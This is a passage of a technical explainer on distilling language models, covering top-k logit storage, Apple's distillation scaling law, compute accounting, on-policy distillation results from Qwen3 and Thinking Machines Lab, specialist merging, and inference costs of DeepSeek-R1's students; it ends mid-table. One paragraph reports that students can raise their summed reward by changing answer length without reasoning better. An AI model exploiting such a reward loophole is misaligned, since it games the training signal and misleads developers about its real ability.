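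Most of those probabilities are close to zero, so developers keep only the largest. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes keeping the teacher's k highest logits at each position, optionally applying a temperature, and converting them into probabilities. The student's logits need no storage because training uses them immediately. At k = 128, with four bytes for each probability and four to identify its token, the 260 petabytes shrink to about 2. *FastDraft* (2024) trains small draft models to propose tokens for a larger model to check. Storing a few logits per token made fine-tuning these models six to nine times faster with no noticeable loss of quality.

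Truncation distorts the target. In the coffee example, keeping only "cup" and "mug" raises them to 62.5% and 37.5% and teaches the student that "sink" has zero probability. In Busbridge and colleagues' tests, pure distillation with k = 128 raised the student's loss by 0.11. Mixing in the actual text at λ = 0.7 brought the loss back to within 0.01 of the result with full distributions, because the text still contains the rare tokens.

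Keeping only the most probable token is worse. The target would always be "cup", and students trained this way became overconfident, increasingly so with more training. Sampling a token at random from the teacher's probabilities avoids this bias, since the target would be "mug" 30% of the time, but it brings back the noise of direct training.

### What developers have disclosed

According to the *Gemma 2* report (2024), Google DeepMind trained the 27B model directly on 13 trillion tokens, then distilled the 9B model on 8 trillion and the 2B model on 2 trillion. The published loss uses only the teacher's probabilities and has no term for the actual token. The developers chose distillation because small models were still improving with more text, but very slowly. The newest needed up to 15 trillion tokens to gain less than 1 or 2%. The developers wanted a richer target at each token to simulate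 training on more text than they had.

Google tested distillation on a 2B model trained on 500 billion tokens. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks when trained directly and 67.7 when distilled from a 7B teacher. The comparison holds the number of tokens equal, but not the compute. Training the student takes about 12 billion operations per token and running the teacher takes another 14 billion, so distillation used more than twice as much compute unless Google could reuse stored teacher outputs.

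The report also gives perplexities for smaller students. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a value of 17 means the model does as well as a random choice among 17 equally likely tokens. Compared with direct training, distillation from a 7B teacher lowered perplexity from 23 to 21 for a 200M student, from 19 to 17 for a 400M student and from 17 to 15 for a 1B student. The distilled 400M model therefore matched the directly trained 1B model, which is 2.5 times its size.

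Other developers have disclosed less. Google says it distills the smaller Gemini 2.5 models and stores a sparse version of the teacher's distribution to save space. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick, which has 17 billion active parameters, with the 288-billion-active Behemoth as its teacher. By the 2N and 6N rules, running Behemoth on a token takes more than five times as many operations as training Maverick on it. Meta limited this extra computation by distilling during Behemoth's pretraining, so it needed separate teacher runs only for additional data. It also varied the balance between the teacher's probabilities and the actual tokens during training, but did not publish the formula.

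NVIDIA makes its Minitron models by pruning a trained model and then training what remains to match the original's probabilities. The pruned model starts with parameters that already work fairly well, so it needs far less training text than a model trained from scratch.

A developer can't work out from this how large the teacher should be, or whether direct training would be a better use of the compute. Busbridge and colleagues at Apple noted that no developer had reported choosing a teacher's size with the total compute in mind, and they set out to measure the trade-off.

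### The distillation scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. The Apple team trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. They used pure distillation at T = 1 and trained each teacher on a different part of the dataset from its students. Some experiments varied the student while holding the teacher fixed, and others did the reverse. The final fit uses 697 distillation runs and 73 direct training runs.

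For direct training of a model with N parameters on D tokens, the predicted loss is

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other part shrinks as the model and the dataset grow. For a student of N_S parameters distilled on D_S tokens from a teacher whose own loss is L_T, the law is

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

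Here L̃_S is the loss the same student would reach by direct training on D_S tokens. The terms work as follows:

- L_T is the starting point. A student with unlimited size and data would copy the teacher exactly and have the same loss. Everything after it describes how far the student's loss differs from the teacher's.
- L_T^(−c₀) grows as the teacher's loss falls, because a better teacher is harder to copy.
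- The square bracket compares the teacher with what the student could learn alone. For a relatively strong teacher, the factor is close to 1. For a relatively weak one, it approaches zero, and the student copies the teacher almost perfectly.
- The last factor shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text.

The second and third terms together produce the capacity gap, in which improving the teacher beyond some point makes the student worse.

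| | A | B | α | β | γ | Other coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 3,355 | 18,186 | 0.408 | 0.431 | 0.452 | E = 1.220 |
| Distillation | 2,243 | 24,181 | 0.321 | 0.637 | 0.764 | c₀ = 2.549, c₁ = 522.6, f₁ = 0.090, d₁ = 1.315 |

As an example, take a 7B teacher trained on 140 billion tokens and a 1B student distilled on 100 billion. The first formula gives the teacher a loss of 2.02, and gives the student 2.24 if it trains directly. The second formula then gives the distilled student

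2.02 + 0.167 × 0.495 × 2.25 ≈ 2.21

Distillation therefore lowers the loss by about 0.03. The formulas can be off by up to about 1%, or 0.02 here, so a difference this small is only a rough indication.

In the law, the teacher's size and training data matter only through its loss, L_T. When the team plotted students' losses against their teachers' losses, teachers of many sizes and token budgets fell on one smooth curve. By the formula, a 2B teacher trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens would match the 7B teacher's loss of 2.02. It should then produce the same student while needing less than a third as much compute to run.

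### Counting the teacher's cost

The total compute has three parts:

operations ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

The first is the student's training, the second is running the teacher on the student's text, and the third is the teacher's training on D_T tokens. Busbridge and colleagues add corrections for attention and vocabulary size, which matter for small models. They consider four scenarios, because which parts to count depends on the developer's situation. The table shows these scenarios for the 1B student and its 7B teacher. The last two columns show what direct training could achieve with the same compute.

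| Costs counted | Situation | Operations | Tokens for direct training | Loss from direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student training | The teacher exists and its outputs are stored | 0.6 × 10²¹ | 100 billion | 2.24 |
| Student training, running the teacher | The teacher exists but must process the text | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 333 billion | 2.18 |
| Student training, teacher training | A new teacher serves many students from stored outputs | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 1.1 trillion | 2.14 |
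| All three | A new teacher serves one student | 7.9 × 10²¹ | 1.3 trillion | 2.14 |

The distilled student has a loss of 2.21 in every row, so distillation beats direct training only in the first row. Running the 7B teacher takes too much compute for such a small student. Using the 2B teacher instead cuts the compute in the second row to 1.0 × 10²¹ operations, but direct training with that much compute would also reach 2.21. Distillation is clearly better on a smaller compute budget. If the student sees only 20 billion tokens, it reaches 2.28 with the 2B teacher, while direct training with the same compute reaches 2.32.

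The best teacher therefore depends on which compute counts toward the budget. If running the teacher counts but training it does not, the best choice is a small teacher trained on far more text than usual. If the developer must train the teacher but can store its outputs for many students, training at the usual compute-optimal ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter reaches a given teacher loss with the least compute. If the teacher is trained and run for only one student, the best teacher at large budgets is only slightly larger than the student.

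The study's main practical result is that distillation beats direct training only when two conditions hold. The student's compute or token budget must be below a threshold that rises with the student's size, and the teacher must already exist or have other uses, such as serving customers or teaching more students. Otherwise, the developer should put all the compute into direct training. The authors say this should be expected, because an indirect route to low loss shouldn't beat optimizing the loss directly. That intuition is reasonable but doesn't prove the result, since ordinary training may not make the best use of compute.

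The paper also estimates that distillation needs roughly three quarters of the compute of direct training to bring a 500M-parameter student to a loss of 2.4, and about half to bring a 10B-parameter student to 2.2. It assigns these figures to the scenario that counts all three uses of compute, which contradicts its finding that direct training is always better in that scenario. The figures probably apply when the teacher already exists.

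### Why direct training catches up

Even with a free teacher, the advantage fades as the amount of text grows. For the same 1B student and a teacher with a loss of 2.02, the formulas give:

| Training tokens | Direct training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| 100 billion | 2.24 | 2.21 |
| 500 billion | 2.16 | 2.15 |
| Unlimited | 2.08 | 2.10 |

The curves cross at around 2 trillion tokens, but they stay so close together over such a wide range that a small error in the fit would move the crossing point a lot.

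The coffee example explains most of this. The teacher's probabilities spare the student from averaging over many noisy observations, but with enough text the noise averages out anyway. Direct training then converges on the real frequencies, while a distilled student still learns the teacher's estimates, including their errors. The student's size limits what it can represent equally under both methods. Distillation ends at the same loss as direct training if the teacher is the best possible, and at a higher loss otherwise. A larger student needs more text to reach its limit, so distillation remains useful for longer.

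The evidence supports the claim that this kind of distillation saves compute without raising the best performance a model of a given size can reach. But that maximum is extrapolated, since no run used more than 512 billion tokens. The team also chose a formula that has the right limit only for particular coefficients, then checked numerically that the fitted coefficients came close.

Direct training also needs new text to catch up with distillation. Busbridge and colleagues point out that an earlier study of image models, which found long distillation to be best, repeated a small dataset many times, whereas they repeated very little. A developer that has run out of good text may never reach the point where direct training catches up. This was Google's reason for distilling Gemma 2. Busbridge and colleagues suggest starting with distillation and switching to direct training later, but they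 did not test this.

### How far the law applies

The law predicts loss on one collection of English web pages. Scores on simple language benchmarks followed the loss closely, but most models performed near chance on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about reasoning. It also did not test trace distillation, although the authors expect their broader findings to apply to it.

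Gemma 2's results suggest that the law may understate the benefit in practice. For a 2B student trained on 500 billion tokens, the law predicts that even the best teacher lowers the loss by only about 0.01, yet Google measured a gain of 7.4 points on benchmarks. Google's teacher may have learned from better data than its student, whereas Apple trained its teachers and students on the same dataset. Benchmark scores may also improve more than the loss does.

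Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, tested that second possibility. They trained 24 teachers of 0.7 to 8 billion parameters on 10 to 300 billion tokens, then distilled each into a 1.7B student on 50 billion tokens of educational web text. For every teacher they tried six values of λ and reported the best. They measured the students' perplexity on similar text and on 11 other collections, including code and mathematics, and their accuracy on 15 benchmarks. The table shows improvements over direct training on the same 50 billion tokens. The last row, calculated from their averages, shows the improvement from direct training on twice as much text.

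| Teacher | Teacher's perplexity | Similar text | Other text | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, 50 billion tokens | 12.1 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| 1.7B, 300 billion tokens | 10.2 | 3.3% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 8B, 30 billion tokens | 10.0 | 3.2% | 5.4% | 4.3% |
| 8B, 300 billion tokens | 6.8 | 4.0% | 7.2% | 2.8% |
| None, 100 billion tokens for the student | | 8% | 11% | 4% |

On similar text, the results agree with Apple's law. The second and third teachers have almost the same perplexity despite their different sizes, and they helped the student equally. On other text, the smaller teacher, which had seen ten times as many tokens, helped more. Lu and Liu conclude that a teacher's loss is a misleading guide to its value beyond the text it trained on. They also found that mixing in the actual tokens generally beat pure distillation, and that weaker teachers needed a lower λ.

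Their claim that the strongest teachers harm benchmark scores is less certain. The difference between 4.3% and 2.8% is about 0.6 points of accuracy, which is smaller than the 0.7-point gap between two of their 3.8B models that differed only in random seed.

The last row of the table supports Apple's accounting of compute. Doubling the text helped at least as much as any teacher on all three measures, allowing for noise in the benchmark scores, and it used less compute than running the 8B teacher on 50 billion tokens. A developer with plenty of text and no stored teacher outputs would have done better by training directly on the text.

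*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Apple's law covers only pretraining on existing text. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) looks for similar patterns when the student writes its own training text.

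## Letting the student write and the teacher grade: on-policy distillation

The methods described so far train a student on text it did not write, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it makes a mistake that its teacher never makes, it ends up in a situation its training did not cover, and further mistakes become more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that it compounds over long tasks. If a student had a 0.1% chance of such a mistake at each token, about 18% of its 200-token answers would contain at least one, compared with 99.8% of its 6,000-token reasoning traces. A student that writes long traces therefore needs to learn to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes, and a teacher's text contains few examples of this.

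On-policy distillation instead trains the student on its own text, which the teacher grades. Training is "on-policy" when the model being trained wrote the text and "off-policy" when the text came from elsewhere.

### The algorithm

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab published a simple version in 2025. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a loop of four steps:

1. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the software records the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability the student gave it.
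2. The teacher reads the answers and computes its own log-probability for each of the same tokens, given the same preceding text.
3. The software subtracts one from the other to get a reward for each token.
4. An RL update makes tokens with a positive reward more probable and tokens with a negative reward less probable. The student then writes new answers.

For token yₜ, after the prompt x and the student's earlier tokens y₍<ₜ₎, the reward is

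Aₜ = ln P_teacher(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − ln P_student(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Averaged over the tokens the student might write, this equals the negative of the reverse KL divergence, KL(student‖teacher). In the earlier example, "She opened the", the even student writes "door", "window" and "Tuesday" a third of the time each, while the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. "Door" and "window" each get ln(0.49 / 0.33) = +0.39, and "Tuesday" gets ln(0.02 / 0.33) = −2.81. The average is −0.68, the negative of the reverse KL of 0.68 in the earlier table.

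Each token's reward does not depend on anything that comes after it. Thinking Machines Lab tried giving tokens credit for later rewards, which is mathematically more correct, but it did not improve the results.

Grading takes much less computing time than writing because the text already exists, so the teacher can process all its tokens in parallel instead of one at a time. The teacher can also grade incomplete answers. However, the developer needs access to the teacher's log-probabilities, and the simple version of the method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens.

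The main advantage of on-policy distillation over RL is that it gives the student more feedback. A verifier gives a 6,000-token solution a single grade, which doesn't show which step was wrong, while the teacher grades each token. But the teacher can only grade what the student writes, so a useful step that the student never writes earns no reward. Developers therefore usually begin with trace distillation, which can raise the probability of tokens the student would never have chosen.

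Thinking Machines Lab credits the idea to DAgger, a method Ross and colleagues introduced in 2010. A learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on those corrections. In 2023, Gu and colleagues' MiniLLM and Agarwal and colleagues' Generalized Knowledge Distillation applied the same principle to language models. MiniLLM used reverse KL as its loss, while Agarwal and colleagues compared several loss functions.

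### Which tokens of a wrong answer lose probability

Suppose the question is "A shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount. What was the full price?" The answer is $50, because $40 is 80% of $50. The student writes "20% of 40 is 8, so the full price was 48." The table gives invented but plausible probabilities for some of the tokens in the student's answer, counting each word or number as one token.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
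|---|---|---|---|
| "20%" | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| "of" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "40" | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| "8" | 0.97 | 0.99 | +0.02 |
| "48" | 0.95 | 0.75 | −0.24 |

Almost the whole penalty falls on "20%", where the solution went wrong. The final "48" is also wrong but receives little penalty, because it follows from the words before it. RL with a verifier would penalize every token of the answer, including the correct multiplication.

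Thinking Machines Lab shows the same pattern in a real answer. A 4B Qwen3 model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, though the answer is zero because the ice melts. The 235B teacher gave its largest penalties to tokens that began the misleading phrases and did not penalize the wrong final answer.

The reward measures how much the student resembles the teacher, not whether its answer is correct. A student that finds a valid but unusual solution loses reward wherever the teacher would have written something else.

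### Qwen3's comparison with reinforcement learning

The best-known evidence for the method comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team distilled six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, from Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Each student first trained on the teachers' answers. It then wrote its own answers and was trained to match a teacher's logits on them.

For the 8B model, the team compared this second phase with RL. Both runs started from the same trace-distilled checkpoint and used only mathematics and code prompts.

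| Training of the 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gained 19 points on AIME 2024 in a tenth of the time that RL took to gain 13. It also scored higher on the other tests, including the science test GPQA, although neither run used science prompts. As in DeepSeek's comparison, the RL result comes from a single recipe.

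The team also measured pass@64, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 64 attempts. RL left it unchanged on both AIME exams, while on-policy distillation raised it from 90.0% to 93.3% on the 2024 exam and from 83.3% to 86.7% on the 2025 exam. The team takes this as a sign that the student learned to solve problems it could not solve before, although each gain amounts to a single problem.

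### The 9- to 30-fold saving

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce Qwen's result in a simpler setup. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 samples from the OpenThoughts dataset, after which the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four answers to each.

The alternative was to continue trace distillation. The lab estimated that the model would need about 2 million samples in total to reach 70%. The table shows the operations needed to get from 60% to 70%.

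| Method | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More trace distillation (extrapolated) | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 0.084 × 10²¹ | 0.082 × 10²¹ |

If the traces already exist, trace distillation costs only the student's training:

1.5 / (0.084 + 0.082) ≈ 9

If the developer also has to generate the traces, the teacher's operations count on both sides:

(3.4 + 1.5) / (0.084 + 0.082) ≈ 30

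Both ratios assume that trace distillation would need 2 million samples, a figure the lab extrapolated from smaller runs and called optimistic for that method. Even fewer may be enough. Guha and colleagues' 7B model reached 69.0% after 1.2 million samples, although it started from a different model. If 1.2 million were also enough here, the savings would fall to about 5 and 15 times.

The post presents Qwen3-32B as the teacher, but according to a footnote, the lab used Qwen3-8B because it performed slightly better, and still counted the compute of the 32B model. Counting the 8B model's compute would increase the compute savings to about 15 and 48 times, so the reported figures are conservative. But Qwen3-8B is Alibaba's finished version of the same base model that the lab was training, and Alibaba made the finished version by distilling larger models. The experiment therefore shows that on-policy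 distillation can pass on ability between two versions of the same model with little compute. Qwen's own comparison is better evidence that an 8B student can learn from a 32B teacher.

On-policy distillation can also help a model regain an ability it lost in fine-tuning, with the original model as the teacher. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of internal company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

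### What the comparison with RL leaves out

Like DeepSeek's comparison of distillation with RL, Qwen's leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The 1,800 GPU-hours do not include the RL stage that raised the 235B model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1% to 85.1%, and Qwen's report doesn't give how many GPU-hours that stage took.

If RL on a 32B teacher takes four times as many GPU-hours as RL on an 8B student, it takes about 72,000. Distilling an 8B student instead of training it with RL saves about 16,000 GPU-hours, so by this rough estimate, five students save more than the teacher's RL used. Alibaba made six smaller models, of various sizes. It would have trained the large models anyway, because it released them too, so using them as teachers didn't add to the training compute.

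Thinking Machines Lab compared the compute needed for RL and for distillation. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL on mathematics, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. RL took 70 steps to reach its final performance, and the copy reached the same level in fewer than 10. The lab estimates that distillation needed 50 to 100 times less compute, partly because it works with shorter texts and smaller batches. But the teacher had to be trained with RL first, so the two runs together used more compute than RL alone and produced two equally good models.

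The lab's explanation is that RL uses most of its compute on search. The model tries many variations on its approach, most of which fail, and training gradually favors the few that work. The student can skip the search and learn only the final approach. In another run, the student roughly matched its teacher after practicing on one mathematics problem, with 5,120 graded answers. By this account, on-policy distillation can reproduce an ability with little compute once RL has found it, but doesn't reduce the compute needed to find it.

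### Why a stronger teacher can fail

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model with two different teachers. When the teacher was the same 1.5B model after further RL, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. It didn't improve at all when the teacher was DeepSeek's 7B distilled model, which was slightly better at mathematics than the first teacher. They then used the 7B model to teach the RL-trained 1.5B model, which lost everything it had gained from RL even though its teacher scored higher.

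DeepSeek had trained its 1.5B and 7B models on the same traces. Li and colleagues conclude that the larger model had learned the same way of reasoning and was better at it, so its token probabilities contained little new information for the smaller one. A useful teacher must have learned something that the student's training did not include. It must also reason in a style similar to the student's, because otherwise the two models favor different tokens from the start.

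Other groups have reported trouble with dissimilar models. *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) found that the training signal becomes unstable when teacher and student differ widely. In *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026), the standard method made Gemma4-E4B-it, already a strong model, substantially worse at mathematics, code and science.

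There is no agreed explanation. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where the most capable teacher also failed, proposes that success depends on whether the teacher's rewards distinguish the student's correct answers from its wrong ones. But Li and colleagues' failing teacher did this as well as their successful one. When scoring one correct and one wrong answer, it gave the correct one a higher average reward 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suspect that the failing teacher's corrections at different tokens partly cancel out in the update, but they haven't tested this.

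Li and colleagues' most practical remedy is to start with trace distillation. A 1.7B student trained first on 200,000 of its teacher's answers ended up clearly better than one that began with on-policy distillation. It also received more training in total, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the order. Using prompts from the teacher's own training helped too, but it made the student's output less varied, so they recommend mixing in other prompts.

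### Long answers and noisy rewards

On-policy distillation removes the student's exposure bias but creates a similar problem for the teacher, which must grade text unlike anything it would write. Li and colleagues measured this by having a teacher take over the student's unfinished solutions. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued, but after 16,000 tokens it was only 2 points higher. Training worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens. With limits of 10,000 and 15,000, it eventually collapsed, and in the 15,000-token run the disorder began at the end of the answers and spread toward the beginning.

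This is a serious concern for agents, whose tasks can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, but it isn't an absolute limit. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra this way on answers of up to 192,000 tokens. That may have been possible because several of its teachers started from versions of the student and still resembled it.

The reward for a single token is also a noisy estimate. In the "She opened the" example, the average reward is −0.68, but each sample gives either +0.39 or −2.81. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, found that this signal becomes unreliable in long answers that drift from what the teacher would write. They propose comparing the two models over several of the teacher's most probable tokens at each position. They also mask special tokens, such as formatting markers, that the two models handle differently.

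Comparing the student and teacher over the full vocabulary removes the sampling noise but takes a lot of memory. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per logit, storing one teacher's logits for a 32,000-token answer takes 6.4 gigabytes. *Muted Distillation* (2026) uses only the sampled token for this reason, and *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) compares the two models on the student's 16 most probable tokens.

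It isn't clear how much the extra tokens help. DeepSeek found that single-token estimates often made training unstable, but Li and colleagues got about the same accuracy from one sampled token as from the 4, 16 or 64 most probable ones. Accuracy was clearly worse only when they used just the single most probable token, because it gives a biased estimate, as it also does in pretraining. Their experiment used a 1.5B student, one teacher and mathematics problems, so the result may not carry over to DeepSeek's much larger runs.

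Even when training is stable, a student can learn the wrong thing. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* found that a student can increase its total reward by changing the length of its answers without reasoning any better, because the rewards add up over the answer. This is a loophole in a reward that Thinking Machines Lab calls "unhackable" because a student can only score well by writing text to which its teacher assigns a high probability. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that students' answers also become less varied, the usual drawback of reverse KL.

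Some runs improve and then get worse. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a 0.6B student learning logic puzzles collapsed halfway through training and never caught up with its 8B teacher. NVIDIA saw some benchmark scores peak within a few steps and then decline, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). In the second stage of training, NVIDIA replaced the teacher's probabilities with a weighted average, 20% from the teacher and 80% from a frozen copy of the student. This limits the penalty for any token to about ln 0.8 = −0.22, so "Tuesday" would lose 0.21 instead of 2.81. The student then moves toward the teacher in smaller steps.

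### Merging specialists into one model

Large developers now also use on-policy distillation to merge their RL-trained specialist models into one. The student answers prompts from every subject, and the specialist in each prompt's subject grades the answer.

In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), RL on all subjects at once brought broad gains, but as the number of subjects grew, each supplied only a small part of every training batch and its signal became diluted. So NVIDIA trained more than ten specialists, each with its own data and methods, and distilled them into the model from the mixed RL stage. It then trained further specialists from the merged model and distilled these and the earlier ones in a second round.

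*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a larger change, replacing the previous model's mixed RL stage entirely with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. DeepSeek compares the student's and teachers' predictions across the full vocabulary, which requires some engineering because each teacher may have trillions of parameters. The system loads teachers from shared storage only when it needs them. It saves the output of a teacher's last hidden layer, which is far smaller than the logits, and recalculates the logits during training. It also sorts samples by teacher, so each chip holds only one teacher's output layer at a time.

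Li and colleagues name GLM-5 as another model trained with on-policy distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialist models into a 250-billion-parameter model.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives the most detailed results. The table shows five of its twelve benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, and BrowseComp tests whether it can find obscure information on the web.

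| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 (the student itself) | 86.2 |

The student matched its specialists in mathematics and competitive programming. It closed most of the gap in bug fixing but only a third of the gap in web search, and its creative writing got worse. Xiaomi's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in all domains is therefore too strong. By default, Xiaomi also adds a reward for correct final answers, so the teachers may not account for all of the gains. Solar Open 2's developers deliberately left out such a reward, which might have let the student surpass its teachers, because they only wanted the student to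 match them.

Simpler methods may do nearly as well. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites Xie and colleagues, who found that for text specialists sharing a base model, well-tuned off-policy distillation matched on-policy distillation, and directly merging the specialists' parameters recovered most of the gains. Another group cited there got less than half the gains from a plain average of the parameters. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* itself, merging the parameters of models that handle both images and text closed 67% of the gap to the specialists, and on-policy distillation then recovered part of the rest. At a much smaller scale, *Latent-MOPD* (2026) combined three 1.5B specialists into a student of the same size. With the standard on-policy method, the student reached 90% of the best specialist's level, averaged over nine benchmarks.

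In these pipelines, RL still produces the new abilities, and distillation combines them in one model. Different teams can improve different specialists at the same time without training in one subject undoing training in another. The developer also has to keep only one model in memory instead of ten or more. But the specialists are usually the same size as the student, so merging them doesn't reduce the computation per token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so by the 2N rule it needs about 98 billion operations per token, however many specialists it was distilled from.

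## What a distilled model saves in use

DeepSeek's R1 students are much smaller than their teacher, unlike models merged from specialists, so they should be cheaper to run. But the cost falls by a much smaller factor than the parameter count.

### Arithmetic and memory for R1 and its students

Like DeepSeek's V3, R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which takes 74 billion operations. Its students are dense models, which use every parameter for every token. The memory figures below assume one byte per parameter and 80-gigabyte chips.

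| Model | Operations per token | Relative to R1 | Memory for parameters | Minimum number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 74 billion | 100% | 671 GB | 9 |
| 70B student | 140 billion | 189% | 70 GB | 1 |
| 32B student | 64 billion | 86% | 32 GB | 1 |
| 14B student | 28 billion | 38% | 14 GB | 1 |
| 7B student | 14 billion | 19% | 7 GB | 1 |
| 1.5B student | 3 billion | 4% | 1.5 GB | 1 |

Only the students with 14 billion parameters or fewer save much arithmetic. The 32B student saves 14%, and the 70B student needs almost twice as many operations as R1, although it has about a tenth of R1's parameters.

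The larger students mainly save hardware. R1's parameters fill at least nine chips, however many people use the model. In its RL system, DeepSeek spread the experts over several groups of chips and kept extra copies of the busiest experts, according to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. A company with few users can replace all of this hardware with a single chip by switching to the 32B student. A large provider gains much less, because it has enough requests to keep R1's chips busy and can spread the cost of the memory over many users. Arithmetic then makes up more of the cost per token, and the 32B student needs almost as much of it per token as R1 does.

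Long reasoning traces shrink the student's advantage further. V3 and R1 compress their KV cache with multi-head latent attention. By the models' published dimensions, at two bytes per value, R1 stores about 70 kilobytes per token and the 32B student about 260. A 32,000-token trace therefore takes 2.2 gigabytes for R1 and 8.4 for the student. A chip that holds the student's parameters has room left for only five such traces at once, far too few to keep its arithmetic units busy.

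### The cost of a solved task

The price per token leaves out how many tokens a model writes and how often its answer is wrong. A better measure includes both:

cost per solved task = price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts needed

If a model attempts each of many problems once, the number of attempts per solved problem is one divided by its accuracy. The table uses this to estimate the operations per solved problem, instead of the price, for R1 and its students. It assumes that all the models write equally long attempts, so only the ratios between rows matter.

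| Model | Billions of operations per token | Divided by accuracy on AIME 2024 | Divided by accuracy on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 74 | 93 | 112 |
| 70B student | 140 | 200 | 243 |
| 32B student | 64 | 88 | 112 |
| 14B student | 28 | 40 | 53 |
| 7B student | 14 | 25 | 37 |
| 1.5B student | 3 | 10 | 18 |

R1 uses 5.3 times as much arithmetic per token as the 7B student, but only 3.7 times as much per solved AIME problem and 3 times as much per solved programming problem. The 32B student's saving is small, and on programming there is none.

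A weakness of this measure is that it ranks the 1.5B student best, even though that model fails 71% of the AIME problems and a user who needs those answers has to get them elsewhere. One option is to try the student first and pass its failures to R1, which requires a verifier. With the 7B student, this would take an average of 14 + 0.445 × 74 = 47 billion operations per token of trace on AIME, 37% less than always using R1. On LiveCodeBench the saving would be 19%. Trying the 32B student first would take more compute than using R1 for everything.

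Without a verifier, a developer can have the student answer many times and take the most common answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the first version of the R1 paper, reports that a majority vote over 64 attempts (cons@64) raises the 7B student's score on AIME 2024 from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's 79.8% for a single attempt. But 64 attempts at 14 billion operations per token come to 896 billion, about 12 times what R1 needs for one attempt.

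The student's lead in that comparison is also only about one problem out of 30, and scores on such a short exam vary a lot between runs. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), the 14B student's scores on the same exam ranged from 56.7% to 80.0% across repeated runs, with an average of about 69%.

The vote can still make sense for someone with a chip to themselves, because the chip has spare arithmetic capacity and can generate 64 short answers in parallel in little more time than one. For a provider with full batches, the extra answers displace other customers' requests.

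### Shorter reasoning at the same size

Distillation can also lower the cost of a task by reducing the tokens used per attempt. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* describes a test on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active parameters. One copy of the model first learned through RL to solve mathematics problems with shorter answers. That copy then taught the original model through on-policy distillation, with no reward for correct answers.

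| Model | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
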